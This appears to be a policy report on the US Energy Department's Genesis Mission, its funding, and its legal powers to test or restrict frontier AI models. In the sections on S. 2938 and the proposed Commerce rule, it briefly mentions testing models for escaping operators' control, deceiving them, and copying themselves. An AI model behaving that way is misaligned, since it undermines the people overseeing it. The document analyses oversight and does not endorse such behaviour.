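### Did the Department meet the August deadline?

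The August deadline was the main test of the Platform, although the Secretary only had to "seek" to meet it if funding was available. In February, Gil told FedScoop that the Department would show a "minimum viable product", the simplest working version, later in the year.

Two events could count as demonstrations of the Genesis Mission's platform. On June 24, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight-test vehicle, and called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". NNSA reported that its staff had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to take the vehicle from design to flight testing much faster than usual and at lower cost. Then, in the summer, the Department launched the American Science Cloud, its system for sharing data and AI models, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

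The Department does not seem to have declared publicly that either event met the requirement. Aires Tide is probably the better candidate, because it is a finished object that flew. But it came before the launch of the American Science Cloud, so it probably used only some of the Platform's parts. The AI's contribution is also unclear, since 3D printing alone can make prototypes quicker and cheaper to build. The Department probably met the deadline in a loose sense, by usefully demonstrating some parts of the system but not the whole.

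### What the companies give and get

On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). They include the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq. Such memorandums usually record an intention to work together and leave the details to later contracts.

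Most of the work with companies now goes through the Genesis Mission Consortium. In July, its members included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies (Department of Energy, 2026). By November, the consortium had grown to around 70 organizations, Gil told Wilkinson (2026).

Members are expected to contribute computing power, staff expertise and AI tokens (credits for using their models). In return, they get access to the Department's data, experts and facilities, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They may also gain customers, because scientists who use a company's model in their research may keep paying for it. OpenAI told FedScoop that it wanted more laboratory researchers to use its frontier models.

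In July the Department valued its partners' commitments at more than $800 million. In November Wilkinson reported that companies had committed $2.5 billion to the Mission as a whole, though the two totals may not cover the same things. Much of the help is in kind, and it costs the companies less than the total suggests if they count tokens and computing at their usual prices. Even so, $2.5 billion is several times what the Department itself has awarded, which may make it harder for the Department to judge these companies' models impartially.

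### The projects

The Department made its first awards, worth $320 million, in December 2025. Most of the money went to national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. The awards paid for building the Platform, including the American Science Cloud.

In March 2026 the Department invited teams to compete for another $293 million. Gil told Axios, in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that the call drew about two and a half times as much interest as any before it. On July 22 the Department selected 278 projects. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the Department could still withdraw during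 negotiations.

The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads. Its team wants to use AI to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

On October 8 the Department announced 12 more large awards, worth $159 million in total, for "super intelligence for science", using the administration's new term for AI. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes the projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer replica of its experimental fusion device, Fermilab will use AI to design chips that can work in extreme cold and radiation, and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. The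 Department chose six smaller projects at the same time, bringing the first year's total to 297.

The Mission has produced few scientific results so far. Projects in the first phase last nine months, according to Granted AI's *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, so teams selected in July will finish in April 2027 at the earliest. Apart from Aires Tide, the Mission's first year mostly produced resources for research, such as computers, agreements and access to models. Gil told Wilkinson that preparing the Department's datasets for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort". Stevens had warned of the same obstacle for FASST.

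The Institute for Progress argues that the Department has taken on too much, because building a general research platform and solving 26 specific problems are different jobs. It says the Department should choose a few problems with measurable results, such as a percentage cut in the cost of nuclear cleanup. The Department has since added more problems to its list. The first two rounds of awards total $613 million, less than a thousandth of one year's American research spending, so the doubling goal depends almost entirely on other researchers adopting what the Mission builds.

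### New money and moved money

Congress has appropriated very little money specifically for this work. The clearest example is the 2025 tax law, passed before the order, which gave the Department $150 million for civilian AI research and NNSA another $115 million. Even if all of that went into the first two rounds, at least $348 million of the $613 million must have come from elsewhere. According to the Institute for Progress, most of the money came from the Department's regular annual budget, including work the Office of Science was already funding, and from the laboratories' discretionary research funds.

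Both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. The Senate's draft bill would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the Department's offices. Congress had passed neither that bill nor a replacement by late November, and a stopgap law was funding the Department at its 2026 level until December 11. Gil wants Congress to write the Mission into law, because a later president could cancel it by revoking the order.

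In testimony published by the House Science Committee (2026), Kratsios described the "more than $5 billion" that the White House announced in July as "total commitments" from across the government, which are not necessarily new money. The White House gave no breakdown, but FedScoop reported some of the components. The Defense Department was on track to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and planned more than $1.3 billion for the following year. The National Science Foundation announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets. These add up to about $2 billion, nearly two-thirds of which was planned for the next fiscal year. Some of the other $3 billion may be existing programs under a new name. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a wider push to steer federal science funding toward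 AI.

Some scientists complain that the Department has taken the Mission's money from their research. The most specific figures come from Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software and has some interest in worrying its customers. It reported that the Department was moving nearly 10 percent of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget to the Mission. That would be about $840 million, more than the first two rounds of awards together, so the figure is either too high or includes other spending. On the same company's site, Almeida (2026) wrote that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third in fiscal 2026. Congress had not asked for such cuts. It had rejected the administration's proposal to cut the Office of Science by 7 percent, and Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars,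 Shifts IIJA Funding* confirms that the office received more than the administration had requested.

In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), an interview published on November 20, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. Three days later, in his interview with Wilkinson, he described the problem as a shortage of money from Congress and said the Mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

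Some research has very likely lost money to the Mission, because a budget that has barely grown cannot cover hundreds of new projects without cuts elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total. Some of the spending probably took no money from other research, because many of the challenges grew out of projects that the laboratories were already running. Some of it also went back to universities, which lead most of the selected projects.

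The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would increase research funding for only one science division, fusion, according to AIP. Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that the Mission should be one part of federal research and not a substitute for the rest (*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

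### What the order requires on security

The order has several security clauses, most of them about who can get into the Platform and what they can take out.

| Subject | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Classification | The Department must run the Platform under classification rules, and outside partners must follow them too |
| Vetting of users | Procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of anyone seeking access |
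| Data | Strict, uniform access rules for outside partners, and a cybersecurity plan for adding datasets |
| Models | Standard model-sharing agreements, protection of trade secrets, and cybersecurity standards for outsiders who use the models |
| Suppliers | Supply-chain security in running the Platform |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Nothing |

Many of these clauses repeat rules that already applied to the Department. The vetting clause could be the most demanding, because the projects selected in July involve 342 institutions, including 157 companies. The Department would have to check many people without slowing down a program whose purpose is speed. Its inspector general had also already found weaknesses in its management of AI and cybersecurity.

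The Secretary's annual report to the President must cover the Platform's condition, users, scientific results and partnerships. It does not have to cover accidents, security breaches or dangerous abilities in models. The order also calls for recommendations on any further legal authority the Mission needs, so the Secretary could use the report to request a larger role. The first report was due on November 24, 2026. Because it goes to the President, the public may never see it.

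The lack of a testing requirement matters even for the Department's own models. Researchers in the Mission are building AI tools that design enzymes and predict the structure of RNA, and some will connect AI agents to robotic laboratories. Most of this work is harmless, but tools for designing useful biological molecules could sometimes help design harmful ones. LawAI, a research group on AI law, urged the government to use the order as an opportunity to update its oversight of research that could do harm as well as good.

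The Department of Energy says that in August 2026 it also started the Genesis Open Models Initiative, under which it plans to release models with open weights. Other scientists could then check and improve the models without asking permission. But the Department could not recall a dangerous model once it was released, so it would need to test each one first. It may well test them, but the order does not require it to.

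### Whose risks the Department must manage

The order creates a program for using AI in research and puts the Secretary in charge of the Department's part. It gives the Department no responsibility for private frontier models, and it has no clause on examining a company's model or on what a company may release. Its general provisions leave every agency's existing legal powers unchanged.

The work since then has followed the same pattern. None of the challenges that the White House announced in July is about testing private models. Three of them, under the heading of protecting the nation from emerging threats, use AI against threats from other sources. They aim to detect biological attacks early, qualify new materials for nuclear weapons faster, and trace nuclear material or bomb debris to its source. NIST, whose center tests frontier models, joined the Mission in July, but its director described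 a contribution in manufacturing and cybersecurity and did not mention that testing.

The Department has to manage the risks of its own AI work, which means keeping classified data secure, protecting the models that companies lend it, and deciding which of its own models are safe to publish. The Mission gives it two of the five roles, building scientific models and securely hosting models made by others. Its testing for nuclear risks began before the Mission and does not depend on it.

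Supporters can fairly argue that the Mission prepares the Department for a larger role. Thousands of laboratory scientists will probably use frontier models every day, and some will find abilities the developers missed. The Department also has a working relationship with nearly all the leading American developers. These are good reasons for another agency to ask the Department for help. But the public descriptions of the company agreements cover research access and give no sign that the Department can test a model before release or delay its release.

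### The Manhattan Project comparison

The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and notes that the Department and its laboratories grew out of that project. The White House's announcement the same day compared the Mission to the Apollo Program instead.

The Manhattan Project had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, which is more than $30 billion in today's money. The Genesis Mission's first two rounds of awards come to roughly 2 percent of that. The Manhattan Project also worked toward a single weapon in a few years, whereas Gil calls the Mission "a decade-long endeavor," and it now has 33 challenges. The Institute for Progress pointed out this difference in the number of goals when there were only 26 challenges.

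The Genesis Mission is also much less secret than the Manhattan Project, whose existence the government hid from the public and even from most of the project's own workers. Some of NNSA's work for the Genesis Mission is classified, but NNSA has publicized Aires Tide, and the wider program involves universities, a $1 billion partnership with Japan and plans to publish model weights. This openness makes sense for most science. A closer precedent is probably the Exascale Computing Project, in which the Department worked with companies on supercomputers and wrote software that scientists could use.

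The most important security difference between the Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project is who owns the technology. The government owned the atomic bomb and could decide who learned how it worked, but companies own the most capable models in the Genesis Mission. The Department can therefore control what its own scientists do with the models, but not the models themselves.

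## What existing law lets the Department require of AI developers

The Department could control AI developers' models only if a law gave it power over them. An agency can generally command a private company and punish it for refusing, attach conditions to something the company wants, or accept help the company volunteers. The Department's known work with AI developers has relied on the last two. But it also has some powers of command, one of which might apply to some AI models.

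### The companies the Department regulates

The Department can give binding orders to several kinds of company, even though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor licensing in 1975.

| Law | What the Department can require | Why it does not reach a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Policy and Conservation Act (1975) | Makers of refrigerators, furnaces and dozens of other products must meet efficiency standards | It concerns the energy a product uses, so at most it could affect the hardware |
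| Atomic Energy Act, section 57b, with the rules in 10 CFR Part 810 | Companies need authorization to give foreign nuclear programs certain technology or help | It concerns nuclear technology, and the rules exempt public information |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | In an emergency, power plants must run and utilities must deliver electricity | It concerns the supply of electricity |
| Atomic Energy Act, sections 234A and 234B | The Department's contractors must pay fines for breaking its nuclear safety and security rules | It applies only to work for the Department |

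The export rules could affect some specialized models. If a company trained a model on a reactor maker's unpublished designs, the company might need the Secretary of Energy's authorization before letting a foreign utility use it. But general-purpose models learn mostly from public material, which the rules do not cover.

The Secretary has used emergency grid orders since 2025 to keep open coal plants that their owners had planned to close. In theory he might try to use one to cut off power to a dangerous training run. A court would probably reject that order because Congress wrote the law for electricity emergencies. Even if the order stood, a company with its own generators could continue the run.

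### Could a model contain Restricted Data?

The Department's strongest claim to authority over AI models comes from the Atomic Energy Act, because nuclear weapons design information is Restricted Data no matter who produces it. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it has pieced the instructions together from public sources.

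The act makes it a crime to disclose any document, model or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data", according to the U.S. Code. The list long predates AI, so "model" presumably means a physical one, but "information" is broad enough to cover a chatbot's answer and perhaps the weights. Disclosure is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe that the data will be used that way. The maximum penalty is life in prison if the person had that intent and ten years if they only had reason to believe.

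A separate offense, 42 USC 2277, requires no such belief about injury. It applies to current and former federal contractors and their employees who knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone not authorized to receive it. Many leading AI developers have federal contracts, but it would be hard to show that a company knowingly communicated an answer that none of its staff had read.

Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation of the Atomic Energy Act. The statute assigns the task of identifying the violation to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose powers have since passed to the Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

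### The Progressive case

The government has used this power against a publisher once. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article. The government sued in March. A federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication the next day and granted a preliminary injunction later that month.

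The government accepted that much of the information was public but argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. Warren was uneasy about stopping a magazine from publishing but thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

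The case is an encouraging precedent for using the act against an AI model, because these models are good at putting scattered public facts together. But it is a weak precedent, because it was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge. It doesn't bind other courts, and no higher court reviewed it.

Zhang and Henderson also point out that Warren required little proof of intent. Once he accepted that the article could injure the country, he seems to have assumed that the publisher had reason to believe it could. A court that followed him might treat an AI company's published warnings about nuclear risks as proof that the company knew of those risks. This would create a bad incentive, because a company that tested its models and published the results would face more legal risk than one that did no testing.

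### What no court has decided

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models whose weights anyone can download and models that users can reach only through the company's service. If nuclear design information can be extracted from published weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, because the company can no longer filter what comes out. With a hosted model, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data.

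Several questions remain open:

- whether the government can constitutionally keep secret something that a private person worked out without classified sources
- whether weights that can produce a design contain it, in the way that a document does
- whether the company, the user or nobody "communicates" an answer that the model wrote
- whether publishing weights counts as speech under the First Amendment, which would make an injunction much harder to get

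Under this theory, if a popular downloadable model turned out to contain Restricted Data, its developers and thousands of ordinary users would all be holding nuclear secrets illegally. A judge would probably look for a narrower reading of the law to avoid that result.

Under the Department's own rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and can't delegate the decision. The Department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though according to FindLaw the announcement need not give any details. The Department does not seem to have announced such a decision about an AI model. If it makes one, a vague announcement would be wise, since naming the model would show foreign spies which model to query.

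Getting evidence may be the biggest practical problem. To win an injunction, the government has to show that a violation has happened or is about to happen. Once a company has released a model, officials can query the model like any other customer. Before release, they would have to guess from the company's earlier models and safety reports, so the Department might need to test the model to get the injunction.

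Zhang and Henderson write that the Secretary could subpoena the developer to evaluate the model's outputs. The act's subpoena power covers testimony and documents, which would certainly include the developer's test results. It is much less clear whether a developer would have to hand over its weights or let laboratory staff query an unreleased model.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises these questions, and to tell developers how to test for them. The Department could probably publish much of this guidance without a new law. But the act would still cover only nuclear information, so it gives the Department no power over a model on the grounds that the model can break into computers, escape its operators' control or help someone make a virus.

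### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 covers far more of the economy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and give them priority, Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to increase production, and Title VII includes the power to demand information from companies.

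Presidents delegate these powers to their cabinet by executive order. *Executive Order 13603* (2012) gave the Secretary of Energy power over contracts for "all forms of energy", and gave the Secretary of Commerce "all other materials, services, and facilities". AI models fall under Commerce on any ordinary reading. Commerce also got the job of studying whether American industry could support the national defense.

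That division explains why President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had Commerce collect reports on large training runs. The act lets the government demand information for studies of industry, and a Commerce bureau already ran such surveys. On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies developing or planning the largest models (Federal Register, 2024). In September it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports.

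The proposal would have required companies to report their training plans, how they protected their weights, and the results of their own red-teaming. It listed tests for help with biological weapons, finding software flaws, influencing events, and a model's ability to copy itself, but did not list any for nuclear weapons. It would not have required a company to let anyone else test its model, so the laboratories could not have insisted on access even under the strongest federal reporting system yet proposed.

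President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule. The statute did not change, so a later president could order the same reports again.

Trump has since changed who holds some powers under the Defense Production Act. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes a March 2026 order that let the Secretary of Energy directly use powers over energy supplies that had mostly belonged to Commerce. In September a White House order, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), extended these powers to the Secretary of the Interior. Both orders concern energy, but they show how easily a president can move powers between departments. Trump could give the Department the act's information powers over AI companies with another short order.

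The Department has mostly used the Defense Production Act to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

The 2012 order may also give the Secretary of Energy a narrow basis for demanding information from AI developers. Its provisions on financial incentives are not limited to energy, and agencies that use them can issue subpoenas once they have defined the purpose of an inquiry. A Secretary deciding whether to subsidize secure computers for AI, for example, could perhaps subpoena developers. The Secretary might also argue that the order covers energy "use" and that training a model uses a great deal of energy. Courts would probably reject both arguments if the real purpose was to test a model for dangerous abilities.

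### Making a company provide its model

Requiring a company to file reports is much milder than forcing it to supply something. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models on the Pentagon's terms, during a dispute over their military uses. By the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen instead to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to Lawfare. No court therefore ruled on whether the act allows the government to compel supply in this way.

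According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the government can clearly require a company to fill its orders first for a product the company already sells, but it is much less clear that it can make a company supply a product it does not offer. The regulations normally let companies refuse orders of the second kind unless Commerce directs otherwise, and the Supreme Court has been skeptical of agencies that claim sweeping powers from ambiguous laws.

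The act would therefore be most useful for testing released models, which officials can usually buy access to anyway. An order to provide an unreleased model for testing would face the objection that Rozenshtein describes, because the company does not yet sell it. The government could answer that the model already exists and that testers want to use it as it is, which is a stronger position than asking a company to retrain one.

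Most of the act's powers expire on December 11, 2026, extended from September 30 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a five-year extension, but its bill would let presidents use Title I only in declared emergencies. If Congress does nothing, Commerce will lose its power to demand reports from AI companies, and a new delegation to the Department would be of little use.

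### Conditions on land, power, data and computers

Where the Department can't order AI developers to do something, it can negotiate conditions with them, for example in a lease. An agency that leases out land can usually set the terms, so the Department could require any company that trains a model on its land to let the laboratories test the model before release. *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research organization, proposed conditions such as a list of every outside software component, security built into the equipment, plans for operating during a cyberattack, and records of when and how the AI systems that run this infrastructure were retrained. These conditions would protect the site, but they would not show whether a model trained there was dangerous.

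The Department does not seem to have published a lease that requires model testing. Such a clause would be easier to defend in court if it covered only models trained at the site, because the government can't use a lease to control everything else a company does. The requirement would also have to bind the company that trains the models. At Portsmouth, the Department deals with SB Energy, and OpenAI is apparently SB Energy's tenant, so SB Energy's contract with OpenAI would have to include the requirement too. The Department can't add terms to a signed lease unless the other side agrees.

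The Department's control over electricity gives it limited leverage over AI developers. It sells power from federal dams, but federal law gives public utilities and cooperatives the first claim on that power. In October 2025 Secretary Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write rules on connecting very large users, such as data centers, to the grid. The commission is part of the Department but makes its own decisions, and its rules concern matters such as cost and reliability. It has no obvious authority to refuse a connection because a company's model is untested.

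The Department's data may be its best bargaining tool in nuclear work, because nobody else can supply it. A company that wanted to train a model on weapons data would have to accept almost any terms. But the leading developers built their general-purpose models without this data, and they don't need the Department's supercomputers either. Conditions on using them would mostly affect universities and smaller companies, which are unlikely to train a frontier model.

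The developers also give the Department computing and access to models through the Genesis Mission, and laboratory scientists increasingly depend on that access. If the Department carried out a threat to end a partnership, it might lose more than the company would.

### Voluntary cooperation

The Department needs no special power to test a model when the developer agrees, as Anthropic did, but the company can set the terms and stop when it likes. Even willing companies need agreements on matters such as who is liable for a leak and what the testers may keep. *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, called for NNSA to establish the "technical and legal tooling" for moving models quickly and securely to its testing facilities. Trump has rescinded it, but the Department can still write standard contracts for this purpose.

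The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, with some protection from antitrust law. The 2012 order gives this power to the agencies that hold other powers under the act, so the Secretary of Energy could perhaps use it to help rival developers agree on a common way to test for nuclear risks. The section on voluntary agreements is one of the few that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

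### A company that refuses

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in its own data center, plans to release it in a month, and will not let the national laboratories test it first. The Secretary of Energy wants to know what he can do immediately.

The size of the training run gives him no power, because no law he enforces depends on it. He can call the company's chief executive, offer to test the model on the company's own computers, and promise to keep the results confidential. The company might well agree. Rozenshtein quotes former judge James Baker's observation that the possibility of a legal order is sometimes enough to get a company to cooperate. But the threat is weaker when the company's lawyers know that the relevant powers belong to the Commerce Department.

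The Secretary can also turn down a company's next request for supercomputer time or refuse to sign a new lease with it. To end an existing agreement, he would have to follow its terms. A company with its own data centers would probably lose little from any of these steps.

The Secretary of Energy can ask the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to demand the results of a company's own tests. Commerce would have to act quickly because the power is due to expire on December 11, and the company might challenge the demand in court. Even if the company complied, the government would get its test results but not the model itself.

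The Secretary's strongest option depends on evidence that a model can reveal nuclear weapons information. If a company's previous model had given NNSA's testers accurate information about warhead design, and its new model was much more capable, the Secretary could subpoena the company's records and decide in writing that the information from the earlier model was Restricted Data. He could then ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction, but he could not go to court himself. Under *42 USC 2271*, the FBI would investigate any suspected crime.

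A judge could act within a day, as Warren did in 1979, and might block the release until the company showed that its safeguards worked. The company might then let the laboratories test the model as the quickest way to get it released. So the Secretary could sometimes delay a model's release, and even get the model tested, without direct power to order either. But if his evidence was about biological weapons or cyberattacks, the Atomic Energy Act would give him no case.

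If the company released the model on schedule, laboratory staff could open accounts and test it without special access, as GAO's auditors did. If they found nuclear design information, the government could go to court, and the company could add a filter to its service. But if the company had published the weights, a court order would come too late to stop people from copying them, much as the government had nothing left to protect in 1979 after the Madison newspaper printed the letter.

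## How bills and executive orders have assigned frontier AI oversight

The Secretary of Energy now lacks power over a company that refuses testing, but Congress could grant it. Two senators have proposed a general program that would do so. Most other lawmakers have preferred the Commerce Department, and the White House has relied mainly on the NSA and Commerce.

### Four possible homes in 2024

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for overseeing models that might help someone make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (archived by AGORA, 2024) would have required a developer to notify an oversight body before starting a training run above 10^26 operations and to get a license before releasing the model. Developers could have released low-risk models with open weights,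 but riskier ones only to vetted customers.

The senators did not choose the oversight body. They listed four options, with a short case for each.

- A new interagency body could draw on experts from across the government. The model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.
- The Commerce Department could use NIST and its bureau for export controls.
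- The Department of Energy knew high-performance computing, oversaw the national laboratories, and had deep experience with Restricted Data, classified information and national security.
- A new agency might suit risks that did not fit any existing agency's job.

The Department's case therefore rested mostly on computing and secrecy. The senators wanted any oversight body to borrow experts in nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber security from other agencies, so weapons expertise did not distinguish the Department from other candidates.

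On December 19, 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran, King, and Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would put frontier AI oversight in the Department of Commerce (U.S. Senate, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, 2024). The sponsors gave no reason for preferring Commerce in their press release, though Moran mentioned feedback from the technology industry and the government (Office of Sen. Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

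The bill's design may explain the choice of Commerce. The new office would have written a "take-home test" for developers to run on their own models. An under secretary of commerce would then have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption of approval. Because the office would mostly have read companies' own results, it would not have needed supercomputers or held model weights, so the Energy Department's main assets would have mattered little. The bill also required cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers, and Commerce had already proposed a similar rule. The bill died about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

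### The bill that chose the Department

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up a program for evaluating advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary could propose a new definition as the technology changed, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

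Every developer of an advanced AI system would have to take part and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy the system's code, training data and weights, along with details of how it was built. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties, and the fine for violating them would be at least $1 million a day. Over a year, that is at least $365 million, or about 7 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $5 billion.

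The program would offer classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give each developer a written report. The testers would look for signs that a system might escape its operators' control, deceive them, help an adversary make weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. They would also look for serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, subjects on which the Department has no special knowledge.

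Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. If the Secretary took the full 90 days to set up the program, 270 days would remain for testing before the plan was due. The plan would recommend standards and licensing rules. It would also have to suggest any changes needed to run permanent oversight, such as a new agency, so federal testing would begin at the Department but could later move elsewhere. The program would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

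### What S. 2938 leaves out

The largest gap is that a bad test result would not stop a release, because the ban on deployment applies only to developers that fail to take part or to hand over what the Secretary requests. The bill does not define "participate," so the Secretary might try to close this gap by reading the word to include waiting until the tests were finished. But a company could challenge that reading in court.

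The bill also does not limit what a developer does with a model internally, because it defines "deploy" as giving someone outside the company access. The Secretary could recommend ways to contain a dangerous model but could not order a company to use them. The bill provides no authority to inspect a company's buildings, no procedure for imposing the fines, and no money for the program. It also has no clause on how the Department should protect the weights it collects, although general trade secret laws would still apply.

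In terms of the five roles, S. 2938 would make the Department a tester with compulsory access to models. The bill goes much further than the 2024 Department of Energy AI Act, under which testing would have depended on the companies' consent, but it would not make the Department a regulator.

The sponsors said little about why they chose the Department. In statements published in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, Hawley argued for testing in general and Blumenthal spoke only of "a federal entity". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gave the usual reasons, which were the Department's supercomputers and security research experience. It also predicted that civil liberties advocates and industry would question choosing an energy agency over an independent commission. Timing may also have mattered. The Commerce center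 had recently dropped "safety" from its name, and FedScoop discussed the bill in the context of President Trump's move away from his predecessor's safety-centered approach.

If a company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and refused to let the laboratories test it, the bill would let the Secretary of Energy request the weights immediately, without having to show that the model might reveal Restricted Data. If the company refused, it would face fines of at least $1 million a day, even if it never released the model. The fines would continue if it did release the model, but the bill has no provision for a court order to withdraw it, though the Attorney General might seek one. If the company complied, laboratory staff could test the model for biological and cyber risks as well as nuclear ones. However, the company could still release the model on schedule even if they found that it gave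 good instructions for making a dangerous virus.

Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year later, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same day that senators did not expect any of the AI bills to move. S. 2938 will die on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

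### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, as published in the Federal Register, gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting the President's cyber and science advisers, CISA and the Defense Department. Commerce has a consulting role through NIST. The order does not name the Department of Energy, although the three agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate".

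Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that some of them can use the model early to better secure critical infrastructure. The order also states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

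This arrangement makes sense if the main worry is hacking, which is the NSA's field. But the order would not cover a model that knew a great deal about weapons design and was mediocre at hacking, so the government would get no early look at it.

### How the framework works in practice

On June 12, ten days after the President signed the order, Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce for its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Export rules can apply to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as to customers abroad, so a company might have to keep a controlled model from some of its own staff. The Department of Energy has a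 comparable power only over nuclear technology.

A company that knows Commerce can do this has a strong reason to take part in the "voluntary" framework. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, argued in August 2026 that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, despite the order's disclaimer. This seems a fair description of the pressure on companies, but how decisions about a particular model are made is harder to determine because the rules are secret.

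A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests are run before a model's wider release and measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what else the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still asked which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Department of Energy could have an undisclosed role in the framework.

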